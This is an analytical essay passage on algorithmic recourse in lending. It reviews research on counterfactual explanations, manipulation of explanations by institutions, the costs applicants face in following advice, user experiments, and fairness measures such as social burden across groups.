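An institution may be able to choose among thousands of true counterfactuals for a single refusal. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh worry that it will search for one that suits it, a practice they call explanation hacking. The name comes from p-hacking, in which researchers try many analyses of the same data and report only those that give a statistically significant result. In both cases, the reported result can be accurate but misleading because of how it was selected.

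*Manipulation Risks in Explainable AI* (2023) shows ten counterfactual algorithms giving widely different explanations, so an institution has many to choose from. This variety can help both the institution and the applicant when they want the same thing, but when their interests conflict, the institution has a reason to pick the explanation that serves it best.

Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026), in *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, give a precise definition. Suppose an institution ranks counterfactuals by some rule, such as "change as few features as possible". It cherry-picks if it reports any counterfactual other than the one its own rule ranks first. In one of their examples, a lender refuses a 30-year-old woman with a temporary job and an income of €25,000. These are two of the changes that would have led to acceptance:

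| Counterfactual | Features changed | Distance from her profile |
|---|---|---|
| Income of €28,000, and male | 2 | 1.044 |
| Income of €26,000, a permanent job, and one year older | 3 | 1.025 |

If the rule is to change the fewest features, the lender should report the first answer, which reveals that gender affected the decision. The lender can hide this by reporting the second answer and saying that it was minimising distance all along. This wouldn't look suspicious, because distance is a respectable measure.

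Hinns and colleagues then tested whether an outside auditor could detect such cherry-picking. This was often very hard, even with full access to the procedure, because ordinary differences between methods and settings changed the explanations more than cherry-picking did. They therefore recommend standard, reproducible procedures over attempts to detect manipulation afterwards. Sullivan and Kasirzadeh discuss a related remedy from science, pre-registration, in which researchers commit to an analysis before they see the results. A bank could likewise fix its search method and cost function before it looks at any applicant.

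Pre-registration would stop a bank from changing its rule after seeing the answer, but a rule chosen honestly in advance can hide the same things. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien (2022) note in *From Explanation to Recommendation* that leaving out immutable features can mask bias. A recourse tool that followed such a rule would leave the woman's gender out of her notice, along with her birthplace, because both are treated as immutable.

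An institution can also tamper with the model itself. In *Counterfactual Explanations Can Be Manipulated*, Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2021) trained neural networks that looked fair to an auditor but secretly offered one group much easier recourse. They exploited a weakness in step-by-step searches like Wachter and colleagues', which can recommend a large change and miss a smaller one that would also get the person accepted. Slack and colleagues trained the models so that the search missed the smaller change when it started from anyone's true record, but found it when the record of someone in the favoured group was first secretly altered by a small amount. In one illustration, changing a man's age by half a year was enough.

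They tested this on data about violent crime in American communities, where the favourable outcome was a prediction of low risk. The average distance to that outcome was 35.7 for mostly Black communities and 35.3 for the rest, so the model looked fair. The secret adjustment reduced the distance for the other communities to 1.8. On German credit data, it roughly halved the distance for men.

The attack works only if the institution knows which search method the auditor will use, and Slack and colleagues tried it only on neural networks. Ustun and colleagues' solver would not miss the nearer solution, but it handles only linear models. Starting the search from a randomly altered record weakened the attack on the crime data, reducing the advantage from about 20-fold to 1.2-fold, but accuracy fell from 81% to 75%.

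Later research has not made auditing much easier. According to *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), a survey of the field, an institution can make an unfair model look fair even to an auditor who sees its predictions, if the auditor relies on after-the-fact explanations and does not inspect the model directly. The survey also covers attacks on SHAP and LIME, two explanation methods that don't give advice. Since explanations can be manipulated whether or not they give advice, the risk of manipulation is not by itself a reason to prefer understanding to recourse.

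### Is it better to know the reason or the way in?

Sullivan and Kasirzadeh instead propose an understanding-first view, in which explanations should help people understand the decision even when the main reason is something they cannot change. We can test this view on their example of the 65-year-old whom the bank refused mainly because of age.

The reason for the rejection is probably more useful to this applicant than the advice. Few people close to retirement can cut their debt and raise their income by as much as the bank wanted. Someone who knows that age was the problem can complain, or try a lender that gives age less weight, without first spending years paying off debt.

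But suppose the applicant could get the loan by paying off $500 this week. Most people would rather do that than start a discrimination complaint that might take a year and fail. Paying does nothing for the next 65-year-old, who will face the same rule, while a successful complaint could help both. Much of the benefit of knowing the reason therefore goes to other people, and someone who needs a loan now may reasonably care more about the path to approval. The understanding-first view is stronger as an account of what institutions owe applicants as a group than as a guess about what each applicant wants most.

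Karlan and Kugelberg (2025), in *No right to an explanation*, doubt that people have a right to such explanations. They argue that in most cases an explanation is unnecessary, impossible to obtain, or a worse way to get the benefits people want from it. They allow exceptions, such as when nothing else would expose an unjustified decision. Age discrimination may not be one of them, because a regulator could submit pairs of applications that differ only in age and see whether the decisions differ. This would protect even applicants who never read their letters. But if no regulator runs these tests, the explanation may be the applicant's only protection.

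Explanations also have to make sense to the people who get them. Pamuk points out that technical disclosures can give the public pages of detail about a model but nothing a layperson can interpret. People then depend on experts, who often work for the companies that built the system. An explanation such as "Your age counted most heavily against you" avoids this problem, but not every model's decisions can be explained so simply.

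Lenders could give both explanations, an objection that Sullivan and Kasirzadeh consider. This would be practical for American lenders, who already give reasons and would only have to add a recommendation. In a single letter, a lender could tell the 65-year-old that age was the main reason, what financial changes would still lead to approval, and how to dispute the decision. This would leave the applicant better off than either explanation alone.

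Telling a rejected 65-year-old how age affected the decision and how much more income would get the loan would not make the decision fair. If the bank would have lent to a younger person with the same finances, it is asking for the extra income partly because of the applicant's age. The explanation reveals this, but the applicant still has to earn the extra income unless the bank changes the decision. An institution that wants to play down the effect of age can also put it in small print under two pages of financial advice.

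### Judging advice by what people can really do

In earlier work, Sullivan and Verreault-Julien set out how institutions should give recourse if they give it at all. Their test for a good recommendation comes from the economist Amartya Sen's capability approach, which judges how well off people are by what they are able to do and be, and doesn't treat having resources or satisfied preferences as enough. For example, someone who owns a bicycle but can't ride it lacks the capability to cycle, while a person who can cycle but prefers the bus has it even if they never use it.

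People also differ in how well they can turn the same resources into opportunities. Sen's followers call the causes of these differences conversion factors, which include disability, discrimination and climate. Two applicants might both be told to get another qualification. One could study for it in the evenings, but the other could not because of childcare. On this view, only the first has recourse, because a change counts only if the applicant has a real opportunity to make it.

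The approach also gives a reason to offer several recommendations. Most researchers who do this want to allow for applicants' unknown preferences, and they choose options that are mathematically far apart. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien would instead vary the time and resources each option needs, so that an applicant could choose, for example, between a quick, expensive route and a slower, cheaper one. Of the 60 methods in a survey they cite, only 16 tried to provide varied options. Too many options, however, can make it harder to act on any of them.

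They are wary of Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's ceiling on cost. An institution rarely knows enough about applicants to say what is too hard for them, and applicants who are told that a route is too hard may wrongly believe it. Venkatasubramanian and Alfano's notice would still describe the route, so the disagreement is only about whether the institution should also say that it is too hard. The institution could avoid the problem by stating the likely time and money involved and letting applicants judge for themselves.

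The capability approach partly answers the responsibility objection. If an applicant has no real opportunity to follow any recommendation, the institution cannot claim to have offered recourse, and so cannot blame the applicant for not using it. Sullivan and Verreault-Julien also argue that offering recourse does not excuse an institution from other ethical standards, including fairness.

It is hard to find out what each applicant can do. A bank's records may show income and debt but not a bad back, a dependent parent or a community that disapproves of women studying. Asking about these things could produce better advice, but it would also give the bank far more private information about people it has just refused. If the bank offers varied options instead, applicants can rule out the impossible ones without telling it why.

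## What it costs a person to follow a recommendation

To recommend the easiest way to be accepted, a bank needs a number for how hard each change would be. The worked loan example used assumed numbers, but a real bank has to estimate them. It can count the changes, measure how large they are, look up where the applicant stands in the population, or ask the applicant.

### Putting a number on effort

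The simplest way to measure the cost of a recommendation is to count how many features it changes. Ahmed and colleagues still score recourse methods partly on this count, because recommendations that change fewer features are easier to understand and carry out. But the count doesn't reflect the size of a change, so doubling an income counts the same as closing a credit card.

Distance measures also take account of how far each feature moves, once the software has rescaled the features using data about other people. Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima (2024), in *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse*, divided each change by the feature's range, so that no feature could contribute more than 1, and added up the results. Here are four recommendations from their study, each of which changed a single feature:

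| Recommended change | Features changed | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Work from home 2–4 hours a day instead of 0–2 | 1 | 0.17 |
| Give up a side job | 1 | 0.20 |
| Reach 1–3 years with the same employer, up from 0–1 | 1 | 0.20 |
| Go from a junior college education to a university degree | 1 | 0.40 |

On this scale, a university degree is only 2.4 times as far away as a couple more hours of working from home.

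The scale also depends on whose data the lender has. Barocas and colleagues imagine one lender whose data make $5,000 of extra income equivalent to a year in the job, and a competitor whose data make it $10,000. Suppose the same applicant could qualify with either lender by getting an $8,000 raise or staying in the job one more year. The first lender would count the raise as 1.6 years and recommend the extra year. The second would count it as 0.8 years and recommend the raise.

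Ustun and colleagues avoid the problem of units by counting percentiles, and propose two formulas for different purposes. For checking a model, they use the largest shift in any one feature:

> cost = the largest value of |Q(new) − Q(old)| across all features

One way to measure the cost of an action is by the largest percentile shift it requires in any single feature, written as a fraction. If the lowest-cost action available to an applicant costs 0.25, the applicant can't be accepted without moving some feature by at least 25 percentiles. In a test on credit card customers, the median cost rose from 0.20 to 0.39 as the model used fewer features. The measure is easy for an auditor to interpret, but it ignores every shift except the largest, so moving five features by 39 percentiles each costs the same as moving one by 39.

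For advice to applicants, they add up the changes and make each step harder near the top. The cost of raising a feature depends on the share of people who are above the applicant before and after the change:

> cost = log(share above before ÷ share above after), added up over all features

Going from the 50th to the 55th percentile of income costs log(50 ÷ 45), or about 0.11. Going from the 90th to the 95th costs log(10 ÷ 5), or about 0.69, more than six times as much. This measure is more realistic than treating both steps as equal, but it still measures how unusual a value is, not how hard it is to reach. For example, having no credit card may be very rare, but anyone who has one can cancel it with a phone call.

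### What the numbers leave out

All of these measures assign costs to changes in features, not to the actions people take to make those changes. Barocas and colleagues note that someone told to increase their income could look for a new job, ask for a raise or work more hours. These actions have different costs, and the same action can cost one person much more than another. *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) gives the example of an applicant who can't take on more shifts because of childcare. Using a debit card for some purchases might suit this person better, since it would reduce how much of their credit limit they use, but a lender that recommends only a higher income wouldn't mention that option.

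Effort also tends to increase in steps rather than in proportion to the change. The loan example assumed that each extra dollar of income took the same effort, so it could recommend half a raise. In practice, finding a new job takes about the same effort whether it pays $5,000 or $10,000 more.

Time can change which route is best. Suppose a loan applicant could qualify by earning $5,000 more or by staying in the job for six more months. Barocas and colleagues note that if the raise would take six months of gruelling work, the applicant might as well wait. But someone who needs the loan now and has an offer of a better-paid job would prefer to be told about income.

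A recommendation can also affect parts of life unrelated to the loan. Barocas and colleagues describe someone who is about to change jobs for better health insurance when a lender advises them to stay longer with their current employer. Following this advice could get them the loan but leave them without the better insurance. Side effects can also be good, as when a raise improves someone's life in many other ways, so an applicant might sensibly pursue one even if the lender calculates that another route takes less effort.

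The recommendation a person follows can also affect the cost of the loan itself. Most recourse methods treat approval as a yes-or-no outcome, but lenders also set interest rates. An applicant who follows a recommendation to earn more might qualify for an expensive loan and never learn that paying off debt would have got them a cheaper one.

### Three applicants with the same record

Suppose three people apply to the bank in the loan example, each with an income of $40,000 and debt of $20,000. Their records are identical, so the bank refuses all three.

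The first person faces the costs assumed earlier. The second supports two relatives and has little left over each month, so repaying debt takes twice the usual effort. The third can't work longer hours or repay more than $5,000.

| Applicant | Effort to earn $10,000 more | Effort to repay $6,667 | Best route |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual costs | 5 | 4 | Repay debt |
| Supports two relatives | 5 | 8 | Earn more |
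| Fixed hours, repays $5,000 at most | Impossible | Impossible | None |

A bank that uses the same cost function for everyone would tell all three applicants to repay $6,667. That is good advice for the first, but the second would put in 60% more effort than necessary. The third might repay $5,000, reach a score of 3.5 when the bank requires 4, and be refused again with $5,000 less in savings.

Budde and colleagues, in *From Universal to Individualized Actionability*, represent such differences in two ways. *Hard constraints* list the features that a particular person cannot change, such as the third applicant's income. *Soft constraints* describe how difficult the remaining changes are. They multiply the standard cost of changing each feature by a personal weight and add up the results:

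> personal cost = w₁ × cost₁ + w₂ × cost₂ + …

The second applicant has a weight of 1 for income and 2 for debt.

The bank can't find these weights in its records, so it has to ask applicants. Budde and colleagues suggest three ways it could do this before making a recommendation. Applicants could sort features into those they can change and those they can't, rank the ones they can change by difficulty, or give each a difficulty score. Even a score simplifies a lot. In their example, a person could easily raise their income, but only by 10%, and could raise their savings by 50%, but with great difficulty.

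In simulations by Budde and colleagues, hard constraints of this kind substantially reduced how often the recommendations led to acceptance and how realistic the resulting profiles were. That doesn't justify leaving them out, because without them the impossible advice given to the third applicant would be counted as a success. Some of the apparent loss of performance therefore comes from counting such people correctly. Soft constraints lowered performance less, but the method still sometimes recommended changing the feature that a person least wanted to change, because a high weight discourages a recommendation without ruling it out.

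Budde and colleagues assume that applicants will answer honestly, since a false answer would only get them worse advice. That seems right if the bank uses the answers only to give advice. But an applicant who admits that they can't earn more, or that a relative depends on them, may reasonably worry that the bank will consider this when they next apply.

Even applicants who answer honestly give up some privacy. Barocas and colleagues call this an autonomy paradox because an institution that wants to give people more control over their lives first has to intrude on them. If lenders looked for the missing facts on social media, people might start hiding friendships to protect their credit. They acknowledge that giving up privacy can be worthwhile. Clients, for example, tell their lawyers very private things, but lawyers have a legal duty to act in their clients' interests, and lenders usually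 don't. Barocas and colleagues suggest considering a similar duty for institutions that explain their decisions.

*Personalized Algorithmic Recourse with Preference Elicitation* (2022) introduced PEAR, a method that estimates a person's costs from their answers to a few questions. In simulations, its recommendations cost less and succeeded more often than those from methods that don't personalise. However, PEAR's developers acknowledged that research on recourse still lacked tests on real users, partly because it is hard to recreate the experience of being treated unfairly in a decision that affects your life. In the human evaluation for *Low-Cost Algorithmic Recourse for Users With Uncertain Cost Functions* (2021), for example, three computer science undergraduates imagined being 100 different people and judged the recommendations on their behalf.

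### Whether people prefer the shortest route

Minimising distance makes sense only if people prefer plans that require less of them. Tominaga and colleagues tested this with 362 employed people in Japan who were interested in getting a car loan. Participants imagined applying for a two-year loan worth a third of their annual income, and submitted 16 facts about themselves, such as education, job title and working hours. After two weeks, everyone received a rejection and five recommendations.

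The researchers drew these recommendations from a pool of 4,057 other people's profiles. For each participant, they chose the profile that required the fewest changes, the one at the smallest distance from the participant's own, and three at random, excluding changes that were impossible or very rare. Participants rated each plan from 1 to 7 on whether it was a reasonable explanation for the rejection (which Tominaga and colleagues call accepting it) and on whether they would carry it out. The analysis covers 1,738 ratings.

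| Question | Effect of number of changes | Effect of distance |
|---|---|---|
| Is it a reasonable explanation? | F = 0.00, p = 1.00 | F = 0.89, p = 0.35 |
| Would you carry it out? | F = 18.46, p < 0.001 | F = 20.81, p < 0.001 |

The size of a plan affected how willing people were to act on it, but had no detectable effect on whether they found it reasonable. Willingness was highest for the smallest plans, fell as the plans grew, and then levelled off. So once a plan is long, shortening it a little may not make people more willing to follow it. Tominaga and colleagues suggest setting a firm upper limit on the size of recommendations.

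The comments help explain why participants answered the two questions differently. Small plans were appealing to follow, and one person whose plan was to work slightly longer hours would do it "in a heartbeat". But small plans also made the rejection look arbitrary. A participant whose plan was to get a university degree wrote "That's it?" and gave it 2 out of 7 as an explanation. Another participant's plan had ten changes, including a promotion from employee to company president, and they gave it 7 because their career was so different from the one in the plan. Nobody could use that plan as advice, but it persuaded this participant that the bank had a reason to refuse them.

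The ratings of explanations are hard to interpret, because participants may have disliked the small plans for being small or for being implausible, and the experiment can't separate the two. The imaginary bank secretly refused anyone who asked to borrow more than a quarter of their annual income, and everyone had asked for a third. The recommendations never mentioned income, because the researchers wanted to test a variety of other features. Participants who doubted that working from home more would get them a loan were therefore right.

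The rejection was also hypothetical. No one had lost a car or needed to find money for a course, and promising longer working hours in a questionnaire takes no effort. The study can show which plans people find more attractive, but not how many would follow one after a real refusal. Participants also had no existing loans, so we can learn little from their answers about people in debt, whom a lender would most often tell to repay.

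Tominaga and colleagues found that individual differences also helped to explain the ratings. This supports personalising recommendations, although they leave open which differences matter.

### When the advice ignores a deadline

A recommendation can work as promised and still be bad for the person who follows it. Upadhyay and colleagues tested this in three online experiments, which analysed 100, 100 and 102 participants. Participants played career counsellors helping students who had been turned down for an internship. They could choose up to four courses for each student over three semesters, and each course raised one of four skills by one star. The students were short of money and at risk of eviction, so they needed to be accepted as soon as possible. Participants earned a small bonus if their student got in, and more if it happened sooner.

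The hiring model used only the stars, not the timetable or the rent. In half the tasks in the first experiment, the timetable allowed a student to take the recommended courses in two semesters. In the other half, the recommended courses took three semesters, although a different set would have worked in two.

Some participants saw counterfactuals for some tasks and reason codes for others. A counterfactual was an example of star ratings that would have got the student accepted. Reason codes listed the three most important skills in order but didn't say how many stars the student needed. Upadhyay and colleagues expected counterfactuals to get more students accepted, but the acceptance rates were similar, at 78.5% with counterfactuals and 77.2% with reason codes. When the timetable conflicted with the recommendation, successful students took an average of 2.90 semesters with counterfactuals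 and 2.47 with reason codes, a large effect (r = −0.61, where 0.5 in either direction is conventionally large). When there was no conflict, counterfactuals were slightly faster, at 2.00 semesters against 2.08.

Most participants had simply followed the counterfactual. With reason codes, they had to work out their own plan, and more of them thought about the deadline.

The second experiment compared reason codes to bars showing how much each skill mattered. The extra information did not significantly raise acceptance, and it made successful students take slightly longer when the timetable was awkward (2.62 semesters against 2.52).

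In the third experiment, participants saw two counterfactuals instead of one. This raised acceptance to 88.1%, compared with 72.3% for reason codes. The effect on speed depended on the timetable:

| Could the student follow the advice in two semesters? | Two counterfactuals | Reason codes |
|---|---|---|
| Yes, both recommendations | 2.00 semesters | 2.01 semesters |
| Only one of the two | 2.13 | 2.34 |
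| Neither | 2.95 | 2.36 |

A second option therefore helped when it fit the student's timetable. When neither option fit, participants mostly followed one of them anyway, and some felt they had no choice.

Upadhyay and colleagues give most weight to the slow results, since real institutions will rarely know everything that matters to an applicant. But the averages for speed include only students who were accepted. In the third experiment, two counterfactuals led to about 16 more acceptances per 100 students. When neither option fitted the timetable, accepted students waited about 0.6 of a semester longer. Whether the extra acceptances justify the longer wait depends on how much worse it is to be refused again than to wait. The first experiment had no such trade-off because acceptance rates were about the same.

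Only 26%, 24% and 25% of participants in the three experiments preferred reason codes to the alternative, even though participants did as well or better with reason codes on several measures. People praised counterfactuals for being specific and easy to follow, but those same qualities led them to miss the faster route. A lender that chose its notices by customer satisfaction could therefore give people advice that keeps them waiting longer.

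These reason codes were much better than the ones in many rejection letters, because they ranked the skills correctly and listed only skills a student could improve. When Cheon and colleagues applied SHAP to home-equity loans, often none of the features it listed could get the applicant accepted if changed alone. Participants in the experiments had also already practised the task with feedback, and they were planning for someone else. The experiments show that following a single recommendation can leave people worse off than working out their own plan, but they don't show that lenders' current letters would do better than recourse.

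### What happens when people act on credit advice

Field experiments on credit advice can show what happened to people's actual borrowing. The two below show what can happen when people with tight budgets get a suggestion that seems easy to follow. They do not test algorithmic recourse, because nobody in them received a personal list of changes that would reverse a refusal.

*Does Knowing Your FICO Score Change Financial Behavior?* (Homonoff, O'Brien and Sussman, 2019) studied 406,994 people with student loans from the American lender Sallie Mae. From June 2015, all of them could see their FICO score, a widely used credit score, and two reason codes on the lender's website. The researchers randomly assigned about 90% of the borrowers to receive quarterly emails saying that the score was available. Those borrowers were about 8 percentage points more likely than the rest to look at the page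 during the first year.

After a year, 17.5% of people who received no emails had a payment at least 30 days late, and the emails reduced that share by 0.7 percentage points. They also raised credit scores by 0.7 points on average. These effects are small, but most people who received the emails never looked at their score. For people who looked because of the emails, Homonoff and colleagues estimate that late payments fell by 9 percentage points and scores rose by about 8 points. These estimates assume that the emails affected people only by getting them to look. By the end of the second year, the effect on late payments had faded and was no longer statistically significant, while the effect on scores had largely lasted.

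Some people may have benefited just from finding out their score, rather than from learning how to improve it. In a follow-up survey, people who had received the emails were less likely to overestimate their score, but no better at identifying actions that would raise it. This is weak evidence, because only 3,511 people answered. The largest fall in late payments, 3.2 percentage points, was among people with scores between 600 and 638. The tenth of borrowers with the lowest scores benefited much less. Two-thirds of their overdue accounts were already at least 90 days late, and a reminder to pay on time is little help to people who cannot afford to pay.

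Burke, Jamison and colleagues (2022), in *Credit Building or Credit Crumbling?*, tested a more demanding step: taking out a credit-builder loan, which is designed to give people a record of paying on time. They ran the trial at a credit union in St. Louis, where customers made 12 monthly payments of about $54 and got $50 back after each one, so the loan cost them about $48 in total. The credit union reported the payments to credit bureaus as if this were an ordinary loan. A standard cost function would probably rate opening such a loan as very easy.

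The researchers randomly offered 1,531 members who had expressed interest either the loan straight away or the loan after about 50 minutes of online financial education. Staff rarely enforced the education requirement, but it still put people off. Within 18 months, 12% of that group had opened a loan, while 30% of the others had. Comparing the two groups shows the effect of making the loan easier to get.

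On average, it had no detectable effect on credit scores (an estimated change of −1.9 points, with a standard error of 2.7). But after six months, scores rose by about 15 points among the third of people with the least recent borrowing through instalment loans, and fell by about 17 among the third with the most. The researchers found a similar split after a year, but no evidence of one after 18 months.

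People who already had instalment loans seem to have struggled to make another payment each month. They fell behind more often, probably mostly on their other loans. Nearly two-thirds of everyone in the trial began with less than one monthly payment in their credit union accounts, and about 40% of those who opened a credit-builder loan were more than 30 days late on it at least once. A payment that late stays on an American credit report for seven years. Following the advice cost little money, but it lowered some people's credit scores.

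Unlike childcare or a sick relative, existing loans are already in a lender's records. Burke and colleagues point out that providers could easily check for them before offering the product. A bank can therefore learn about some differences in personal cost without asking intrusive questions.

Barocas and colleagues suggest also using records of what people in a similar position did before they were eventually accepted. These records would be closer to real life than rescaled distances, but Burke and colleagues' trial shows how they could mislead. Among people offered the loan straight away, those who took it improved their scores by about 11 points more than those who didn't. Since the offer had no effect on average, Burke and colleagues conclude that the people who took the loan were already improving. A lender that looked only at its successful customers would have credited the loan, and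 might have recommended it to the people whose scores it lowered.

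## Unequal costs between social groups

If the people who find a recommendation hardest to follow are mostly women, mostly Black or mostly young, the difference in cost also raises a question of fairness between groups. To check for this, an auditor needs a cost figure for each group, but researchers disagree about whose costs it should include.

### Whose costs to count

The simplest measure covers everyone the model refuses. In *Equalizing Recourse across Groups*, Gupta, Nokhiz and colleagues (2019) take each refused applicant's distance to the decision boundary, average it within each group, and compare the averages:

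> average cost for a group = mean of c(x, z) over its refused members

Here z is the nearest accepted profile. In *CERTIFAI*, Sharma, Henderson and Ghosh (2019) made a similar comparison with counterfactuals from a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters and recombines candidate answers. They called the result "burden".

Milli, Miller and colleagues (2018), in *The Social Cost of Strategic Classification*, count only qualified people, which in lending means people who would repay. They define *social burden* as the average cost these people must pay to be accepted, with a cost of zero for anyone the model accepts straight away:

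> social burden for a group = mean of c(x, z) over its qualified members

A perfect model would accept every qualified applicant at once, so the ideal social burden is zero.

An invented example shows how the measures can disagree. A bank receives 1,000 applications from each of two groups, and 500 in each group would repay. Every refused applicant needs 4 units of effort to be accepted.

| | Group A | Group B |
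|---|---|---|
| Refusals among the 500 qualified | 50 | 200 |
| Refusals among the 500 unqualified | 450 | 450 |
| Average cost among the refused | 4 | 4 |
| Average cost over the whole group | 4 × 500/1,000 = 2 | 4 × 650/1,000 = 2.6 |
| Social burden | 4 × 50/500 = 0.4 | 4 × 200/500 = 1.6 |

At this bank, refused applicants in both groups face the same average cost, but qualified people in group B bear four times the social burden because the bank wrongly refuses four times as many of them.

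Barrainkua, De Toni and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting (Un)Fairness in Recourse by Minimizing Worst-Case Social Burden*, make this objection to equal-cost measures. A model could refuse 1,000 people in one group and 100 in another, and still look fair if the average refused person in each group faced the same cost. They break social burden into two factors:

> social burden = average cost for qualified people who are refused × share of qualified people who are refused

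Social burden is the better measure of harm caused by the institution's mistakes. Someone who would have repaid a loan may spend a year reducing debt to get the decision they should have had at the start. Social burden is harder to measure, though, because banks see repayments only from the people they accept. Researchers therefore use datasets that record an outcome for everyone.

### Why equal error rates are not enough

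A model can make mistakes equally often in two groups and still offer them unequal recourse, because the effort needed to reverse a wrongful refusal can differ. Suppose a bank refuses 10% of qualified applicants in each group, but those applicants need 2 units of effort to be accepted in group A and 8 in group B. The social burden, which is the refusal rate multiplied by the effort, is then 0.2 for group A and 0.8 for group B.

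Recourse can be unequal even if the model makes no mistakes. Von Kügelgen, Karimi and colleagues (2020), in *On the Fairness of Causal Algorithmic Recourse*, describe two groups with the same average income, but with incomes in one group spread twice as widely. A credit card company approves everyone above the average, which in this example is always the correct decision. Half of each group gets a card. Refused applicants fall short of the average by about 0.8 units of income on average in the group with the narrower spread, and by about 1.6 in the other.

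Von Kügelgen and colleagues consider this unfair because people in one group have to work harder for the same result. Yet the social burden is zero in both groups, since the company refuses nobody who qualifies. The two measures rest on different moral claims. Social burden concerns what an institution owes people it has wrongly refused, while equal cost among the refused implies that people who do not yet qualify are also entitled to an equally easy route to acceptance. The second claim is harder to defend.

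Their main objection to Gupta and colleagues' measure is that distance doesn't account for how one change affects another. The lender in the earlier causal example adds an applicant's salary to five times their bank balance. Suppose two applicants have identical records and are both $25,000 short. The first belongs to a group whose members save 30% of any raise, so a $10,000 raise is enough, as before. The second belongs to a group whose members save only 10%, because they pay higher rents, and needs a raise of about $16,700. Both are equally far from the decision boundary, so comparing distances would miss this difference.

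Von Kügelgen and colleagues therefore use a causal model to find each person's least costly successful action, and compare the average cost between groups. They also propose a stricter test for individuals, which compares each applicant with a hypothetical twin, the person the causal model predicts they would have been with a different sex or race. Under this test, recourse is fair to the applicant if it would cost the twin the same.

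### What happens when the institution raises the threshold

Institutions sometimes raise the threshold because they expect applicants to inflate their scores. Milli and colleagues prove that whenever this makes an institution's decisions more accurate, it also increases social burden. For a broad class of cost functions, raising the threshold also widens the gap in that burden between an advantaged and a disadvantaged group.

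They consider two kinds of disadvantage. In the first, qualified members of one group tend to look less qualified on paper. For example, an employer might treat grammatical errors as a sign of carelessness and underrate careful applicants writing in a second language.

In the second case, both groups have the same records, but change costs one group more. If every change costs group B 50% more, its social burden is always 1.5 times group A's. When a higher threshold raises A's burden from 2 to 4, B's rises from 3 to 6, so the gap doubles from 1 to 2. But the ratio stays the same, so an auditor who reported only the ratio would miss the wider gap.

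Milli and colleagues tested the first case on 301,536 American credit scores. Among borrowers who repaid their loans, Black borrowers tended to have lower scores than white borrowers. Raising the threshold therefore increased the extra burden on Black borrowers, whatever cost per point the researchers assumed. They used real scores and repayments but did not measure the costs, and they applied the same cost per point to everyone. They think it plausible that Black borrowers also find it harder to raise their scores, since Black workers earn less on average.

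### Reducing the heaviest burden

An institution can close a gap in social burden between groups by raising the burden on the better-off group. Barrainkua and colleagues therefore recommend also looking at the worst-case social burden, which is the burden on the most burdened group. This follows the philosopher John Rawls's idea of judging an arrangement by how the worst-off people fare under it.

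Their training method, MISOB, works in three steps:

1. Train the model briefly in the ordinary way.
2. Find the qualified people it refuses, and calculate what recourse would cost each of them.
3. Train it again with more weight on those people, then repeat steps 2 and 3.

The weight depends on each person's share of the total cost:

> weight = 1 + α × number of people × (this person's cost ÷ total cost)

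With 1,000 people and α set to 0.3, someone who bears 1% of the total cost gets a weight of 4, so a mistake about them counts four times as much as usual. People the model already accepts keep a weight of 1. The method works without data on anyone's race or sex, although an auditor needs that data to check the result.

Barrainkua and colleagues tested MISOB on Adult, a set of American census records from 1994 that researchers use to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year. They compared it with an ordinary neural network and with a standard correction that equalises the share of qualified people accepted in each group. These are the results with one of the three recourse methods they tried:

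| | Ordinary training | Equalised acceptance | MISOB |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 81% | 80% | 82% |
| Highest burden, by race | 4.56 | 4.96 | 3.01 |
| Gap in burden, by race | 0.03 | 0.61 | 0.85 |
| Highest burden, by sex | 4.73 | 24.46 | 2.59 |
| Gap in burden, by sex | 0.54 | 13.98 | 0.33 |

MISOB widened the gap between racial groups, but it lowered the burden on every group compared with ordinary training, by about a third even for the group with the highest burden. An auditor who looked only at the gap would have preferred ordinary training.

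The standard correction made men and women equal by accepting almost nobody of either sex. (This is hard to reconcile with its reported accuracy. Only about 24% of people in the data earn more than $50,000, so refusing everyone would be right about 76% of the time.)

MISOB reduced the burden partly by accepting more people. In the racial group where qualified people did worst, the share of qualified people accepted rose from 27% to 52%. Since overall accuracy hardly changed, the model must also have accepted more unqualified people. If these were loans, some of the extra borrowers would default, which could leave them worse off than if they had been refused.

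The method also reduced the highest burden on two credit datasets, where Barrainkua and colleagues compared people over 30 with younger people, but these results are less convincing. On the German credit data, the highest burden with the same recourse method averaged 13.78 over ten runs, with a standard deviation of 39.10. On the other dataset, the neural network was right only 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Every test also measured cost by distance, so none covers cases where one group finds the same change harder to make than another.

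### Applicants who drop out of the average

Average costs can also mislead because they leave out people with no recourse, who have no cost to include. Suppose two rejected applicants need 2 and 10 units of effort to be accepted, for an average of 6. If the bank changes its model and leaves the second applicant with no way to be accepted, the average falls to 2, and recourse appears to have become easier.

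Boxer and Neill (2025), in *Realizing the Promises of Algorithmic Recourse through Reliability, Accessibility, and Fairness Principles*, avoid this by giving every applicant a burden score from 0 to 1. Accepted people score 0 and people with no recourse score 1. Everyone else scores in between, with higher scores for costlier recommendations. They also calculate each person's *excess burden*, which is how far their score exceeds that of their hypothetical twin of another race or sex.

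They then train the model to keep prediction errors, burden and excess burden low, and to spread the excess burden evenly between groups. They don't require the excess burden to be zero, because that would generally mean dropping every feature that race or sex affects, which could leave the model with almost no features.

One of their tests used records of Black and white law students and models that predicted whether each student would get above-average first-year grades. The table shows results for a small neural network, averaged over 50 runs.

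| | Trained for accuracy | Trained for equal average cost | Boxer and Neill's method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refused students with recourse | 77% | 68% | 100% |
| Gap between Black and white students | 51 points | 93 points | 0 points |
| Average cost, where recourse exists | 0.194 | 0.149 | 0.119 |
| Error rate | 41% | 42% | 45% |

Training the model to equalise average cost made access to recourse far more unequal. Almost all the refused students in one group had a way to be accepted, compared with almost none in the other. This is strong evidence against using average cost as the only test of fairness.

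The error rates are a reason for caution about Boxer and Neill's own method. Each is the average of the model's error rates for qualified and unqualified people, so tossing a coin would give 50%. On the law data, their method raised the error rate almost halfway from its original level to 50%. On their simulated mortgage data, every method had an error rate between 50% and 52%, so none of the models made useful predictions. It is easy to offer everyone low-cost recourse if the model's decisions barely depend on their qualifications. The German credit results are more encouraging, since the cost of recourse fell by about a third while the error rate rose only from 41% to 43%.

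### When groups receive different advice

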